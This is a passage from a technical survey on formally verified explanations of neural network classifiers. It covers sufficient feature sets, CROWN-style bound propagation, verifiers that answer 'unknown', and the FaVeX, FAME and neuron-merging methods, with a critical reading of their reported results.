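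Adding the losses no longer works, because a free feature can appear in several small networks and must have the same value in all of them. Suppose one network takes x₁ and x₂ as inputs and another takes x₂ and x₃, with x₂ free and x₁ and x₃ fixed at 1. Their outputs are −2 and 3 if x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 if x₂ is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so {x₁, x₃} is sufficient, but adding the two worst cases gives −4.

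Strong sufficiency requires the class to stay the same even when the small networks use different values for the same free feature. Every strongly sufficient set is therefore sufficient, but {x₁, x₃} in the example is not strongly sufficient. This stricter condition lets the verifier analyze each small network separately.

A MILP solver then finds the smallest strongly sufficient set. It has one yes-or-no variable for whether each feature is fixed, and further variables that record which features are free in each small network. It minimizes the number of fixed features, subject to

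(sum of the losses for the chosen free features) ≤ |F(v)|,

where F(v) is the model's score at the explained input. A network that reads two features has losses for three nonempty free sets. With 23 features and a network for every feature and every pair, that makes 782 losses. The verifier supplies only lower and upper limits on each, so the solver runs once with the optimistic limits and once with the pessimistic ones. If both runs return the same number of fixed features, the pessimistic solution is a smallest strongly sufficient set. If not, the verifier narrows the limits and the solver runs again.

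If there are few interactions, strong sufficiency is unnecessary. The algorithm puts features in the same group whenever a chain of interactions connects them, and treats each group as one small network. No feature then belongs to two groups, so the overall worst case is exactly the sum of the groups' worst cases, and the result is a smallest abductive explanation in the ordinary sense. The running time depends on the size of the largest group, since a group of s features has 2ˢ possible free sets.

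*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* tests both versions on nine tabular data sets with a radius of 0.1. With networks for all pairs, the strong-sufficiency method was faster than deletion on eight data sets, but its explanations were the smallest on only four. With sparse interactions, its explanations were the smallest on all nine, as the theory guarantees. On HELOC they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two deletion orders. Both orders took about 3,000 seconds on average, which suggests that many runs hit a limit. On California housing, the sizes were almost equal, at 15.7% for the sparse method and 15.8% for deletion. The paper reports that the sparse method was slower only on California housing, but in its results deletion with the sensitivity order was also faster on the diabetes data, at 59 seconds compared with 69.

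The sparse model classified 74% of HELOC cases correctly, compared with 69% for the purely additive model in the February paper, though the training may also have differed. On bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs of interacting features to 93.0% with groups of up to four. The method explained every input when the model used pairs or triples, but had much more trouble with groups of four.

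### Networks trained to output their own sufficient sets

A network can also learn to name a sufficient set along with its prediction, so that nobody has to search for one afterward. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues add a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside S changed, and training minimizes

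prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · cardinality loss.

The prediction loss penalizes predicting the wrong class. The faithfulness loss penalizes predicting a different class on the changed input. The cardinality loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output, so it favors small sets. Without it, the network could select every feature.

For sufficiency within a perturbation radius, the changed input comes from a gradient attack that moves the free features by up to ε in search of another class. With ε at 0.12, the results on images were:

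| Data set | Pixels in S | Sets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

Producing the set takes a fraction of a millisecond, although each training step costs at least twice as much as usual.

These percentages are measured rather than proven. Training lowers the average loss but doesn't guarantee that any particular set is sufficient. Any counterexample the attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the true share of sufficient sets can be lower than the table's figures but not higher.

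The small size of the sets is also hard to interpret, because training against attacks on nearly all the pixels probably makes the network itself more robust. If the network becomes robust to every change within ε, even the empty set is sufficient, and the selected pixels explain nothing.

For text, Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing every word outside S with a fixed mask symbol. Checking whether S is sufficient then takes one run of the network, because there is only one changed input. The sets passed this test for 98% of film reviews. Removing "for all inputs" from the definition lowers the complexity of finding a smallest such set from Σ₂ᴾ-complete to NP-complete, but the guarantee then covers only that one replacement.

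For small image networks, a verifier could supply the missing proof. The average MNIST set has about 11 pixels, so one verifier call could check whether it is sufficient, and if it is, about 11 more could remove any unnecessary pixels. But these queries would be difficult because more than 770 pixels would be free to vary from the start.

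## Explaining with verifiers that can answer "unknown"

In practice, even a complete verifier runs with a time limit of seconds or minutes and returns "unknown" if it reaches that limit. An incomplete verifier may also return "unknown". Explanation algorithms then have to handle three possible answers instead of two. How often a verifier returns "unknown" depends on how it computes its bounds.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

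Interval bound propagation loses track of how neurons depend on one another. Suppose a network predicts a class as long as its margin, the gap between that class's score and the closest rival's, is above 0. Suppose also that the margin is

m = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where the two ReLU terms come from two separate neurons that happen to compute the same value. The margin is always 0.6, so x is irrelevant. But if x ranges from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and concludes that m could be as low as 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4.

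Linear bound propagation instead describes each neuron by expressions in x. When x lies between 0 and 1, both neurons are active and equal to x, so they cancel and the lower limit is exactly 0.6.

If x ranges from −1 to 1, both neurons are unstable, and no single line matches a ReLU. CROWN, a method from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses the ReLU between two lines. For a neuron whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it,

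αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. To find a lower limit on m, we replace the neuron that is added with its lower line and the neuron that is subtracted with its upper line:

m ≥ 0.6 + αx − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.1 + (α − 0.5)x.

For every x in the range, the right-hand side is at least 0.1 − |α − 0.5|. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) states CROWN's usual rule, which sets α to 0 if |l| ≥ |u| and to 1 otherwise. Here the rule gives α = 0, and the resulting lower bound of −0.4 is too low for the proof. Setting α to 0.5 raises the bound to 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

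α-CROWN finds such slopes automatically. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat every α as an adjustable number and improve the bound by gradient steps. Every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without risking a false proof. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains. That slope is 0.5 in the example, which happens to be the best choice. For the margin 0.1 + ReLU(x), however, a slope of 0.5 gives −0.4 and a slope of 0 gives 0.1, so no fixed rule suits every neuron.

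In a deep network the calculation runs backward from the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the steps:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each of these neurons with its lower line if its weight is positive, and with its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed those neurons, which gives an expression in the layer before.
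4. Repeat until only the input features remain, then set each feature to whichever end of its range makes the expression smallest.

The lines require limits l and u for every neuron, which the same procedure can compute by treating that neuron as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. FAME uses linear bounds like these to free many features at once.

If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program in which each ReLU's input and output can be any point in the triangle formed by the two ReLU pieces and the upper line. The method of Xu and colleagues can sometimes give a tighter bound than that program, because adjusting the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u for later neurons. But the gradient steps may not reach the best slopes.

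### Splitting the problem into cases

The best slope gives a bound of 0.1 in the example, although the true margin is 0.6. If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, even the best slope would give only −0.1. Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting the region and bounding each part separately. If it splits x at 0, both neurons are inactive in one half and active in the other, so the bound is exactly 0.4 in both.

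α,β-CROWN typically begins with a gradient search for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of bound propagation, and splits only if neither settles the question. On a graphics processor it can bound tens of thousands of parts at the same time. To choose which feature's range to halve, it can compare each feature's coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of its range, and pick the largest. This suits problems with few inputs. With many, the number of parts grows exponentially, so verifiers for images usually split unstable neurons into an active and an inactive case instead.

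Even after every neuron is split, the verifier can still answer "unknown", as the same example shows. Two neurons give four cases, and the two in which one neuron is active and the other inactive are impossible because both neurons have the same input. Plain linear bound propagation doesn't rule them out. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, it computes m = 0.4 + x and allows x to fall to −1, which gives −0.6. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier returns "unknown". Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason, and that it becomes complete if a linear program checks the remaining cases for contradictions.

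*Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes the conditions of each split when it computes bounds. In the impossible case just described, the active neuron requires x ≥ 0, so subtracting βx from the margin for any β ≥ 0 leaves a valid lower limit. With β = 1, that limit is 0.4 + x − x = 0.4, which is positive, so the case needs no further splitting.

Xu and colleagues' method was much faster than older verifiers. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, it averaged 82 seconds per query and exceeded the one-hour limit on 1.6% of queries. An earlier method that solved a linear program for every case averaged 2,855 seconds and timed out on 54%.

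### How an "unknown" affects an explanation

Suppose the x in the first example, with the constant 0.6, is one feature of an explained input, and the deletion algorithm tests whether it can vary from −1 to 1. With interval bounds or CROWN's fixed slopes, the verifier answers "unknown", so the algorithm keeps x fixed. With optimized slopes, the verifier proves that x can vary, so the algorithm frees it. Both explanations are sufficient, but the one from the weaker verifier includes a feature it doesn't need. This is why VeriX's explanations grew when Wu and colleagues gave it a verifier that uses only bound propagation.

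Recording why each feature stayed fixed is therefore useful. A feature with a counterexample can't be dropped from the final set, but one kept because the verifier answered "unknown" may not be needed.

An "unknown" affects contrastive explanations similarly. The algorithm leaves the feature free, and the last counterexample still shows that the free features can change the class, though some of them may be unnecessary. The problem is worse for the hitting-set loop that finds smallest explanations. If the verifier can't decide whether a candidate set is sufficient, the loop can't return the set and has no counterexample to use in choosing the next one. It can skip the candidate and continue, but the set it eventually returns may not be the smallest.

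### When one pass is not enough

A set of features is verifier-minimal if the verifier used can't prove that any of them can be dropped. With a complete verifier, one pass of the deletion algorithm returns such a set, because a feature that can't be freed early can't be freed later either. The same argument works for an incomplete verifier only if its bounds never get looser when the region shrinks.

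Interval bounds have this property, but CROWN's bounds with the usual slope rule do not. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* gives a counterexample with a single ReLU. When the input range is [−3, 2], the rule sets α = 0 and the lower bound is 0. Narrowing the range to [−1, 2] changes α to 1 and loosens the lower bound to −1.

This is enough to make the deletion algorithm fail. Take the margin m = 0.5 + ReLU(p + q), which is always positive, and an explained input with p = q = 0. Let p range from −1 to 2 and q from −2 to 0.

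| Free features | Range of p + q | Lower limit on m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −1 to 2 | −0.5 | unknown |
| q | −2 to 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| p and q | −3 to 2 | 0.5 | proved |

If the algorithm tests p first, it gets "unknown" and permanently fixes p. It then frees q and returns {p}. But the same verifier can prove that p and q may both vary, so {p} isn't verifier-minimal. If the algorithm tests q first, it frees both features and returns the empty set.

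A second pass would free p. In general, the algorithm must repeat passes until one frees nothing, which can take many more calls. Using the better of the interval and linear limits or optimizing the slope would also solve this example. With the best possible slopes, bounds would never loosen on a smaller region, because the triangles in the equivalent linear program only shrink, but gradient steps don't guarantee finding those slopes. A time limit can cause the same problem, since the search may happen to split neurons in a better order on the larger region.

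### Verifier-optimal explanations

On large networks the verifier may find no counterexamples at all, and then every feature in the explanation is there because of an "unknown". De Palma and colleagues, whose FaVeX paper appeared at the ECOOP conference in 2026, propose a definition that takes the verifier's limits into account. It divides the features into three groups: invariants R, which the verifier has proved can vary together, counterfactuals C, and unknowns U. (A "counterfactual" here is a feature, not a changed input.) The explanation consists of C and U, and the definition has three conditions:

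1. The verifier proves that the prediction stays the same when R is free, but can't prove it when any single feature from C or U is free as well.
2. When R and U are free, the verifier answers "unknown".
3. When R, U and any one feature from C are free, the verifier finds a counterexample.

A complete verifier leaves no unknowns, and the definition then reduces to an ordinary abductive explanation within the perturbation radius.

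The deletion algorithm needs one change to compute such an explanation. When the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm adds the tested feature to U and leaves it free in all later tests, although the feature still counts as part of the explanation. More features can then vary, so counterexamples are easier to find.

The paper's example is a small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The radius is 0.6, and the algorithm tests the features in order. Under both definitions, it proves that x₁ to x₅ can vary and finds a counterexample for x₆. After that the two runs differ:

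| Feature tested | Standard definition | Verifier-optimal definition |
|---|---|---|
| x₇ | unknown, stays fixed | unknown, stays free in later tests |
| x₈ | proved, with x₁–x₅ free | counterexample, with x₁–x₅ and x₇ free |
| x₉ | unknown, with x₁–x₅ and x₈ free | counterexample, with x₁–x₅ and x₇ free |
| Explanation | {x₆, x₇, x₉} | {x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉} |

De Palma and colleagues accept the new, larger explanation because it also ranks the features. They regard x₆, x₈ and x₉ as more important than x₇.

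But this result breaks the first condition. The standard run proved that x₈ can vary along with x₁ to x₅. Those are exactly the invariants of the new run, so x₈ should have been an invariant too. The algorithm missed this because it tested x₈ only with x₇ also free. The paper's only proof that FaVeX satisfies all three conditions is that it does so by construction, which isn't true for the first condition.

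Combining the two runs gives a better answer than either alone. The combined answer keeps the standard explanation {x₆, x₇, x₉}, in which x₈ is free. The new run's counterexample for x₈ changes only features among x₁ to x₅, x₇ and x₈, so it shows that x₇ can't be dropped from this set. The counterexample for x₆ also remains valid. Only x₉ is still unknown, and all three conditions hold with C = {x₆, x₇} and U = {x₉}.

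The example also shows that a counterexample proves less under the new definition. In the standard algorithm, a counterexample can change only the tested feature and others that the verifier has proved harmless, so it proves that the tested feature has to stay in the explanation. Under the new definition, it can also change the unknowns, and one of those may be responsible for the change of class. If all the unknowns could vary together with the invariants without changing the class, C would be an abductive explanation by itself, but the verifier can't establish this, because otherwise they wouldn't be unknowns.

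Once U contains a feature, few others are likely to become invariants, because the verifier would have to prove the property for a larger region than one it has already failed on. If it succeeded, the proof would also cover the features in U, and the algorithm could free them all, but FaVeX frees only the feature it is testing.

### How FaVeX saves time

FaVeX works with either definition. Like VeriX+, it sorts the features and tries to free them in batches, halving each batch that fails. It starts with all the features at once and gives batch queries a tenth of the time limit for single features. Once it reaches a single feature that it can't free, it stops using batches and tests the remaining features one at a time. If the order is good, most features that can be freed come before that point, so batches of the remaining features would mostly fail.

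FaVeX also reuses the cases from earlier searches. In the nine-feature example, the proof for x₈ under the standard definition splits one neuron and then, in the branch where that neuron is inactive, splits another, which gives three cases. When FaVeX tests x₉, it starts from these three cases instead of searching for useful splits again. Each neuron is either active or inactive, so the cases still cover every input in the larger region and the proof remains valid. FaVeX discards the stored cases if there are too many.

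The third technique restricts the search for counterexamples. A failed search still yields a point that comes close to changing the class. For the next query, FaVeX keeps that point and varies only the newly freed feature, starting from 128 values in parallel.

De Palma and colleagues compared FaVeX with the VeriX and VeriX+ search strategies, using the same verifier and feature order. The networks in the first comparison had two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons. The table gives the average number of seconds per explanation, under the standard definition, over 100 images from each data set.

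| Network and data | One at a time (VeriX) | Binary search (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

FaVeX was up to 13 times faster than binary search on the smaller networks and up to 16 times faster on the larger ones, but only about 3 times faster on MNIST. Most of the gain came from the restricted search. For the larger GTSRB network, reusing cases cut the average time from 477 seconds to 275, the restricted search cut it to 55, and the switch to single features cut it to 30. With a complete verifier, all these strategies would return identical explanations. Here the average explanation sizes differed by at most 0.03 pixels, so "unknown" answers had little effect on networks this small.

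### Networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons

For the larger tests, De Palma and colleagues used two convolutional networks trained for robustness, one with about 24,600 ReLUs and the other with about 230,000. They limited each query to 60 seconds and used FaVeX for both definitions. They explained ten images per data set with the smaller network and three with the larger one.

| Network and data | Standard: pixels, time | Verifier-optimal: pixels, time | Of these, with a counterexample |
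|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 ReLUs, MNIST | 248, 45 min | 255, 10 min | 160 |
| 24,600 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 461, 2.5 h | 462, 19 min | 210 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 452, 4.0 h | 457, 1.2 h | 207 |
| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 731, 7.1 h | 733, 1.8 h | 467 |

Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexamples on either network, so it had answered "unknown" for every pixel in those explanations. Under the new definition, it found hundreds of counterexamples and took less than a third as long, and the explanations grew by less than 3%. The average times under the standard definition work out to between 11 and 35 seconds per unresolved pixel, so the verifier seems often to have stopped before reaching its time limit.

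The explanations are still very large. On MNIST with the larger network, 457 of the 784 pixels had to stay fixed, and the verifier left 249 of them unresolved. For one such image, De Palma and colleagues argue that the pixels with counterexamples point to an interpretable change in the digit, while the full explanation is too large to be informative. They base this on how the image looks, and the counterexamples may also depend on unresolved pixels.

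FaVeX's advantage over the other strategies was smaller here. On MNIST with the larger network, it took 4,447 seconds, compared with 7,980 for testing one pixel at a time and 9,165 for binary search. It also found more counterexamples, 207 compared with 142 and 148. On CIFAR-10 it was only 5% faster than testing one pixel at a time. Binary search was the slowest of the three in three of the four tests, as expected when most pixels have to stay fixed. Reusing cases no longer helped.

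The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of quality because it depends on the order of the features. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, VeriX's original order gave 729 pixels with counterexamples, compared with 467 for the order used in the table. But the explanations from the original order contained 945 of the 1,024 pixels, so the count was higher largely because fewer pixels had been freed.

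## Freeing many features at once with linear bounds and reduced networks

We could test every feature of an input at the same time, each on its own processor, but separate tests don't show which features can be freed together. Two features can each be safe to free alone and still flip the prediction when both are freed. The small network, with f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5, gives class 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). If only x₁ or only x₃ varies, f never falls below 0.5. If both vary, (0, 1, 0) is a counterexample with f = −0.5.

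Counterexamples, however, can be combined. Once x₁ is free, the same counterexample shows that x₃ must stay fixed, and it remains valid whatever the algorithm frees later. So the algorithm can look for counterexamples for all remaining features in parallel and fix every feature for which it finds one.

VeriX+ can soundly free a batch of features because a single query lets the whole batch vary at once. But each query checks only one batch, and the traversal order determines which batches the algorithm tries. In FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues use linear bounds from CROWN, which can check a great many batches at once.

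### A budget for each rival class

For each rival class i, CROWN gives a linear function Lᵢ of the features such that

(score of i) − (score of c) ≤ Lᵢ(x)

for every allowed input x, where c is the predicted class. At the explained input v, Lᵢ should be negative. Call −Lᵢ(v) the budget Bᵢ. When feature j moves within its range, it can raise Lᵢ by at most a certain amount, the cost cᵢⱼ. This is the feature's weight in Lᵢ multiplied by the distance from vⱼ to the upper end of the range if the weight is positive, or to the lower end if it is negative.

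In a linear function, the effects of different features simply add up. All the features in a set A can therefore vary together if, for every rival class i,

(sum of cᵢⱼ over the features j in A) ≤ Bᵢ.

Boumazouza and colleagues call this test the abstract batch certificate. (Strictly, equality still allows a tie between two classes.) Losses could be added in the same way for neural additive models, but those losses were exact. Here the features interact inside the network, and the linear function only bounds the result.

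For the small network at (1, 1, 1), there is one output, so we need a lower bound on f. Over the whole region, x₁ + x₂ − 1 runs from −1 to 1, and CROWN's usual rule replaces the ReLU with 0 from below. This gives

f ≥ x₃ − 0.5.

At (1, 1, 1) the right-hand side, and therefore the budget, is 0.5. Varying x₁ or x₂ uses none of the budget, while varying x₃ uses 1. The certificate therefore frees x₁ and x₂ together and leaves {x₃}, the smallest explanation, without needing a traversal order. It doesn't free x₁ and x₃ together, which separate checks would have allowed.

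The number of features that can be freed depends heavily on which linear bound replaces the ReLU. Replacing it with x₁ + x₂ − 1 is also valid and gives f ≥ x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5. The budget is then 1.5 and freeing each feature uses 1 of it, so only one can be freed.

### Choosing the batch

Finding the largest batch is a knapsack problem with one capacity per rival class. With a single rival, the solution is to sort the features by how much capacity they use and free them in that order, smallest first, until the next one doesn't fit. With several rivals the problem is NP-hard, because a feature that uses little of one class's capacity may use a lot of another's. FAME can solve it exactly with a MILP solver or approximately with a greedy rule. The rule scores each feature by the largest fraction it uses of any capacity, then frees features from the lowest score to the highest, skipping any that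 no longer fit.

Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features and two rival classes:

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| j₁ | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| j₂ | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| j₃ | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees j₃ and then j₁, which brings the two totals to 5 and 11. Freeing j₂ as well would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so j₂ stays fixed. Any two of the three features can be freed within budget, but not all three.

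The greedy rule can miss the best batch. Suppose both budgets are 10 and freeing three features would use (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9) of them. The rule frees the first feature, and then neither of the others fits, although those two would have fitted together. Such cases seem to matter little in practice. On four image networks, one round of the greedy rule left explanations that were on average only 6 to 9 pixels larger than the MILP solver's, and it ran about 9 to 13 times faster.

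### Limiting how many features may move

A bound computed with every feature varying at once is often too loose. Lᵢ(v) may even be positive, and then no feature can be freed with the certificate. A smaller region would give tighter bounds, but deciding which features may vary in it would again require an order. FAME instead lets any features differ from the explained input, as long as there are at most m of them, so only the m largest possible changes count toward a neuron's bounds. The certificate is then valid for batches of up to m features.

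In the small network at (1, 1, 1), x₁ and x₂ can't both fall when m = 1. The hidden neuron is then always active, so the bound x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 equals f exactly, but it frees only one feature. When m = 2, the neuron is unstable and CROWN goes back to the looser bound x₃ − 0.5, yet the certificate frees both x₁ and x₂. Since the best m isn't known in advance, FAME tries every m and keeps the largest batch.

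FAME then repeats the procedure, keeping the features in the batch free and letting at most m of the others vary along with them. CROWN computes new bounds for this region. Because the linear functions have changed, FAME has to count the contributions of the already free features again. When FAME can't free more features with any value of m, it tests the remaining ones one at a time with CROWN.

CROWN can't prove that any single feature remaining in the result may vary. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that two features might pass the certificate together when neither passes alone. This is impossible with one fixed set of linear functions, because freeing another feature never tightens the bounds. But it can happen when CROWN computes new bounds for each region, as it did for ReLU(p + q) in the previous section. The final pass may therefore miss such a pair.

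### From CROWN's limit to a minimal explanation

A feature that FAME leaves fixed may be necessary, or CROWN's bounds may be too loose to free it. To tell which, FAME runs a gradient attack for each fixed feature, letting that feature and all the free ones vary. If the attack finds a counterexample, the feature must stay fixed. VeriX+ then uses the verifier Marabou to test only the features for which the attack found none.

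The number of these undecided features is an upper limit on how many the exact pass can remove. Boumazouza and colleagues report it as the average distance to minimality, which makes FAME's explanations look further from minimal than they are. On a convolutional network for MNIST, 104 of the 122 pixels in the average explanation were undecided, but the exact pass removed fewer than 9. On a convolutional network for GTSRB, 220 of 322 were undecided and the exact pass removed none. Most of these pixels were probably necessary, but the attack, which takes only a single gradient step, had not shown it.

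### FAME and VeriX+ compared

The main experiment uses four networks from the VeriX+ experiments, with the same radii. Boumazouza and colleagues ran everything on an Apple M2 Pro processor. They took 100 images per data set and averaged the results over the images that were not robust. The FAME columns give results for the greedy version.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated | FAME with exact pass |
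|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 px, 13.9 s | 448 px, 0.4 s | 225 px, 8.8 s | 224 px, 13.7 s |
| MNIST-CNN | 160 px, 56.7 s | 190 px, 0.5 s | 122 px, 5.6 s | 114 px, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 px, 56.2 s | 243 px, 1.0 s | 333 px, 5.3 s | 333 px, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 px, 185.0 s | 379 px, 1.4 s | 322 px, 7.4 s | 322 px, 138.1 s |

On GTSRB-CNN, FAME found a slightly smaller explanation than VeriX+ in a twenty-fifth of the time. But with the exact pass included, the whole procedure took 138 seconds, compared with 185 for VeriX+, and on MNIST-FC it was no faster than VeriX+ alone.

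The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on GTSRB-FC they averaged 333 pixels compared with 313. In the same row, one round of FAME averaged 243 pixels, far fewer than the repeated version. This is surprising because the repeated version tries every limit in its first round and never fixes a freed feature again, so it should free at least as many features. Perhaps the two averages cover different images, or the implementation skips some limits.

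The MNIST results also depend on how well the baseline, VeriX+, ran. Wu and colleagues reported VeriX+ explanations of 179.5 pixels for MNIST-FC and 100.8 for MNIST-CNN, while the FAME paper's own run of VeriX+ at the same radius gave 280 and 160. FAME's explanations are smaller than those from the FAME paper's VeriX+ run but larger than those Wu and colleagues reported. The FAME paper's run may have produced larger explanations because it gave Marabou less time, since pixels that Marabou doesn't resolve stay in the explanation. On the GTSRB networks, the same run gave slightly smaller VeriX+ explanations than Wu and colleagues reported.

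These four networks are tiny, so a second experiment, on ResNet-2B, is more informative about scale. ResNet-2B is a CIFAR-10 network from the verification competition, trained to resist small perturbations. It has two residual blocks, in which a layer's input is added to its output. Boumazouza and colleagues set ε to 2/255, treated the three color values of a pixel as one feature, and used an A100 graphics processor. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory.

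One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The MILP solver did no better, so the low number was due to the loose bounds, not the greedy rule. Repeating the procedure with limits on m raised the number to 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. This is strong evidence that the limits make the method work on deeper networks.

For the full procedure, including the single-feature tests, the paper reports an average of only 241 free pixels. Adding those tests cannot lower the number of free pixels, so this average must come from a different set of images or a different run. It would leave 783 of the 1,024 pixels in the explanation, while the higher figure would leave 548. Either explanation is too large to point to a part of the picture.

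Boumazouza and colleagues believe these are the first formal explanations for an architecture this complex. Around the same time, FaVeX, from De Palma and colleagues, handled networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, and it can split neurons into cases. FAME uses plain CROWN without splitting, and its developers expect better results from the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN.

### Merging neurons

The other way to save time is to make each verifier call easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues replace the network with a smaller one and return to the full network only when they have to. This approach, called abstraction and refinement, has long been used to verify hardware and software.

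Suppose several neurons in a layer output values close to 1 for every input that the query allows. This often happens with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off toward 0 and 1. The method deletes these neurons, multiplies their output ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the constants of the next layer. Those constants are now ranges, so the reduced network outputs a range for each class, which always contains the original network's score for that class. If the range for the predicted class lies entirely above all the others, the fixed features are sufficient for the reduced network and therefore also for the original.

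The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has three features between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and two classes. The input is (0, 1, 1), with scores of 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. If features 2 and 3 are fixed, the hidden neurons lie in [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. Merging all three into one neuron with the range [3, 7] widens the output ranges, but they still don't overlap:

| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 | Proof? |
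|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | all three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | first two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

When feature 2 is also free, the fully merged network is too coarse for the proof to succeed. Restoring the third neuron narrows the ranges enough, and the proof then succeeds with two hidden neurons instead of three.

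The explanation {feature 3}, which Bassan and colleagues call minimal for this network, is minimal only if the verifier uses interval bounds. Raising the three features from 0 to 1 adds 7, 7 and 8 to the score of class 1 and 9, 9 and 27 to the score of class 2, which also starts 10 points ahead. Class 2 therefore wins for every input, so a complete verifier would free feature 3 too.

The toy example also simplifies the merging by giving all the merged neurons one common range and multiplying that range by the sum of their weights. This is safe here because every weight is positive. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum would be 0, and the two neurons would seem to cancel out even when their values differ. The actual method avoids this error by multiplying each neuron's own range by its own weight. It still loses information because it keeps only the range of each deleted neuron, whereas a precise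 verifier can track how neurons depend on one another.

### Refining until the explanation is minimal

Sufficiency carries over from the reduced network to the original, but minimality doesn't. A feature that must stay fixed in the reduced network may be unnecessary in the original. For each feature, the algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. Build a reduced network for the query in which this feature and all those already free may vary. At the start, keep 10% of the neurons.
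2. If the verifier proves that the class can't change, free the feature.
3. If not, take the verifier's counterexample and run the original network on it. If the class really changes, fix the feature for good.
4. Otherwise, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again, if necessary until the network is complete.

For the next feature, the algorithm starts from the network size that last gave a proof instead of returning to 10%, because the next query is harder. With the same traversal order, it finds the same explanation as the deletion algorithm would on the full network.

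This holds only if the verifier can settle every query on the full network. Two of the three networks in the main experiments use sigmoid neurons, which the exact methods for ReLU networks can't handle. The verifier, CORA, bounds the outputs approximately, so the explanations for these two networks may be minimal only relative to what CORA can prove.

The user can stop the algorithm at any time, because the features still fixed always form a sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues also suggest that the amount of the network each pixel's proof required is informative. In one traffic sign, for example, the algorithm freed the pixels of the red circle with only 10% of the neurons, and they interpret this to mean that the circle matters little. But pixels early in the traversal order are easier to free, so the network size required partly reflects that order.

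### Sizes and times

The MNIST network in the main experiments has seven layers of 200 sigmoid neurons and is much larger than those in the VeriX+ experiments. The CIFAR-10 network is convolutional with ReLUs, and the GTSRB network is convolutional with sigmoids and classifies all 43 types of sign. The radius was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose network was not very robust. The table compares the deletion algorithm on the full network with the version that merges neurons. The sizes come from runs with time limits of 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB.

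| Data set | Average time, full network | Average time, merging | Size at the limit, full network | Size at the limit, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 px | 204 px |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 px | 308 px |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 px | 231 px |

Merging reduced the time by between 36% and 56%. For GTSRB, it fell from about six and a half hours to just under three. The explanations were also smaller because of this speedup, since both methods would arrive at the same set if they had enough time.

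A single query on the GTSRB network took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. On CIFAR-10, the time rose only from 0.90 to 0.93 seconds beyond 50% of the neurons, which may be why gradual refinement helped little there. With the size fixed at 70% throughout, the average CIFAR-10 explanation at the time limit had 311.5 pixels, only about three more than with refinement. On MNIST, the best fixed size tested, 50%, gave 285.5 pixels, compared with 204 with refinement.

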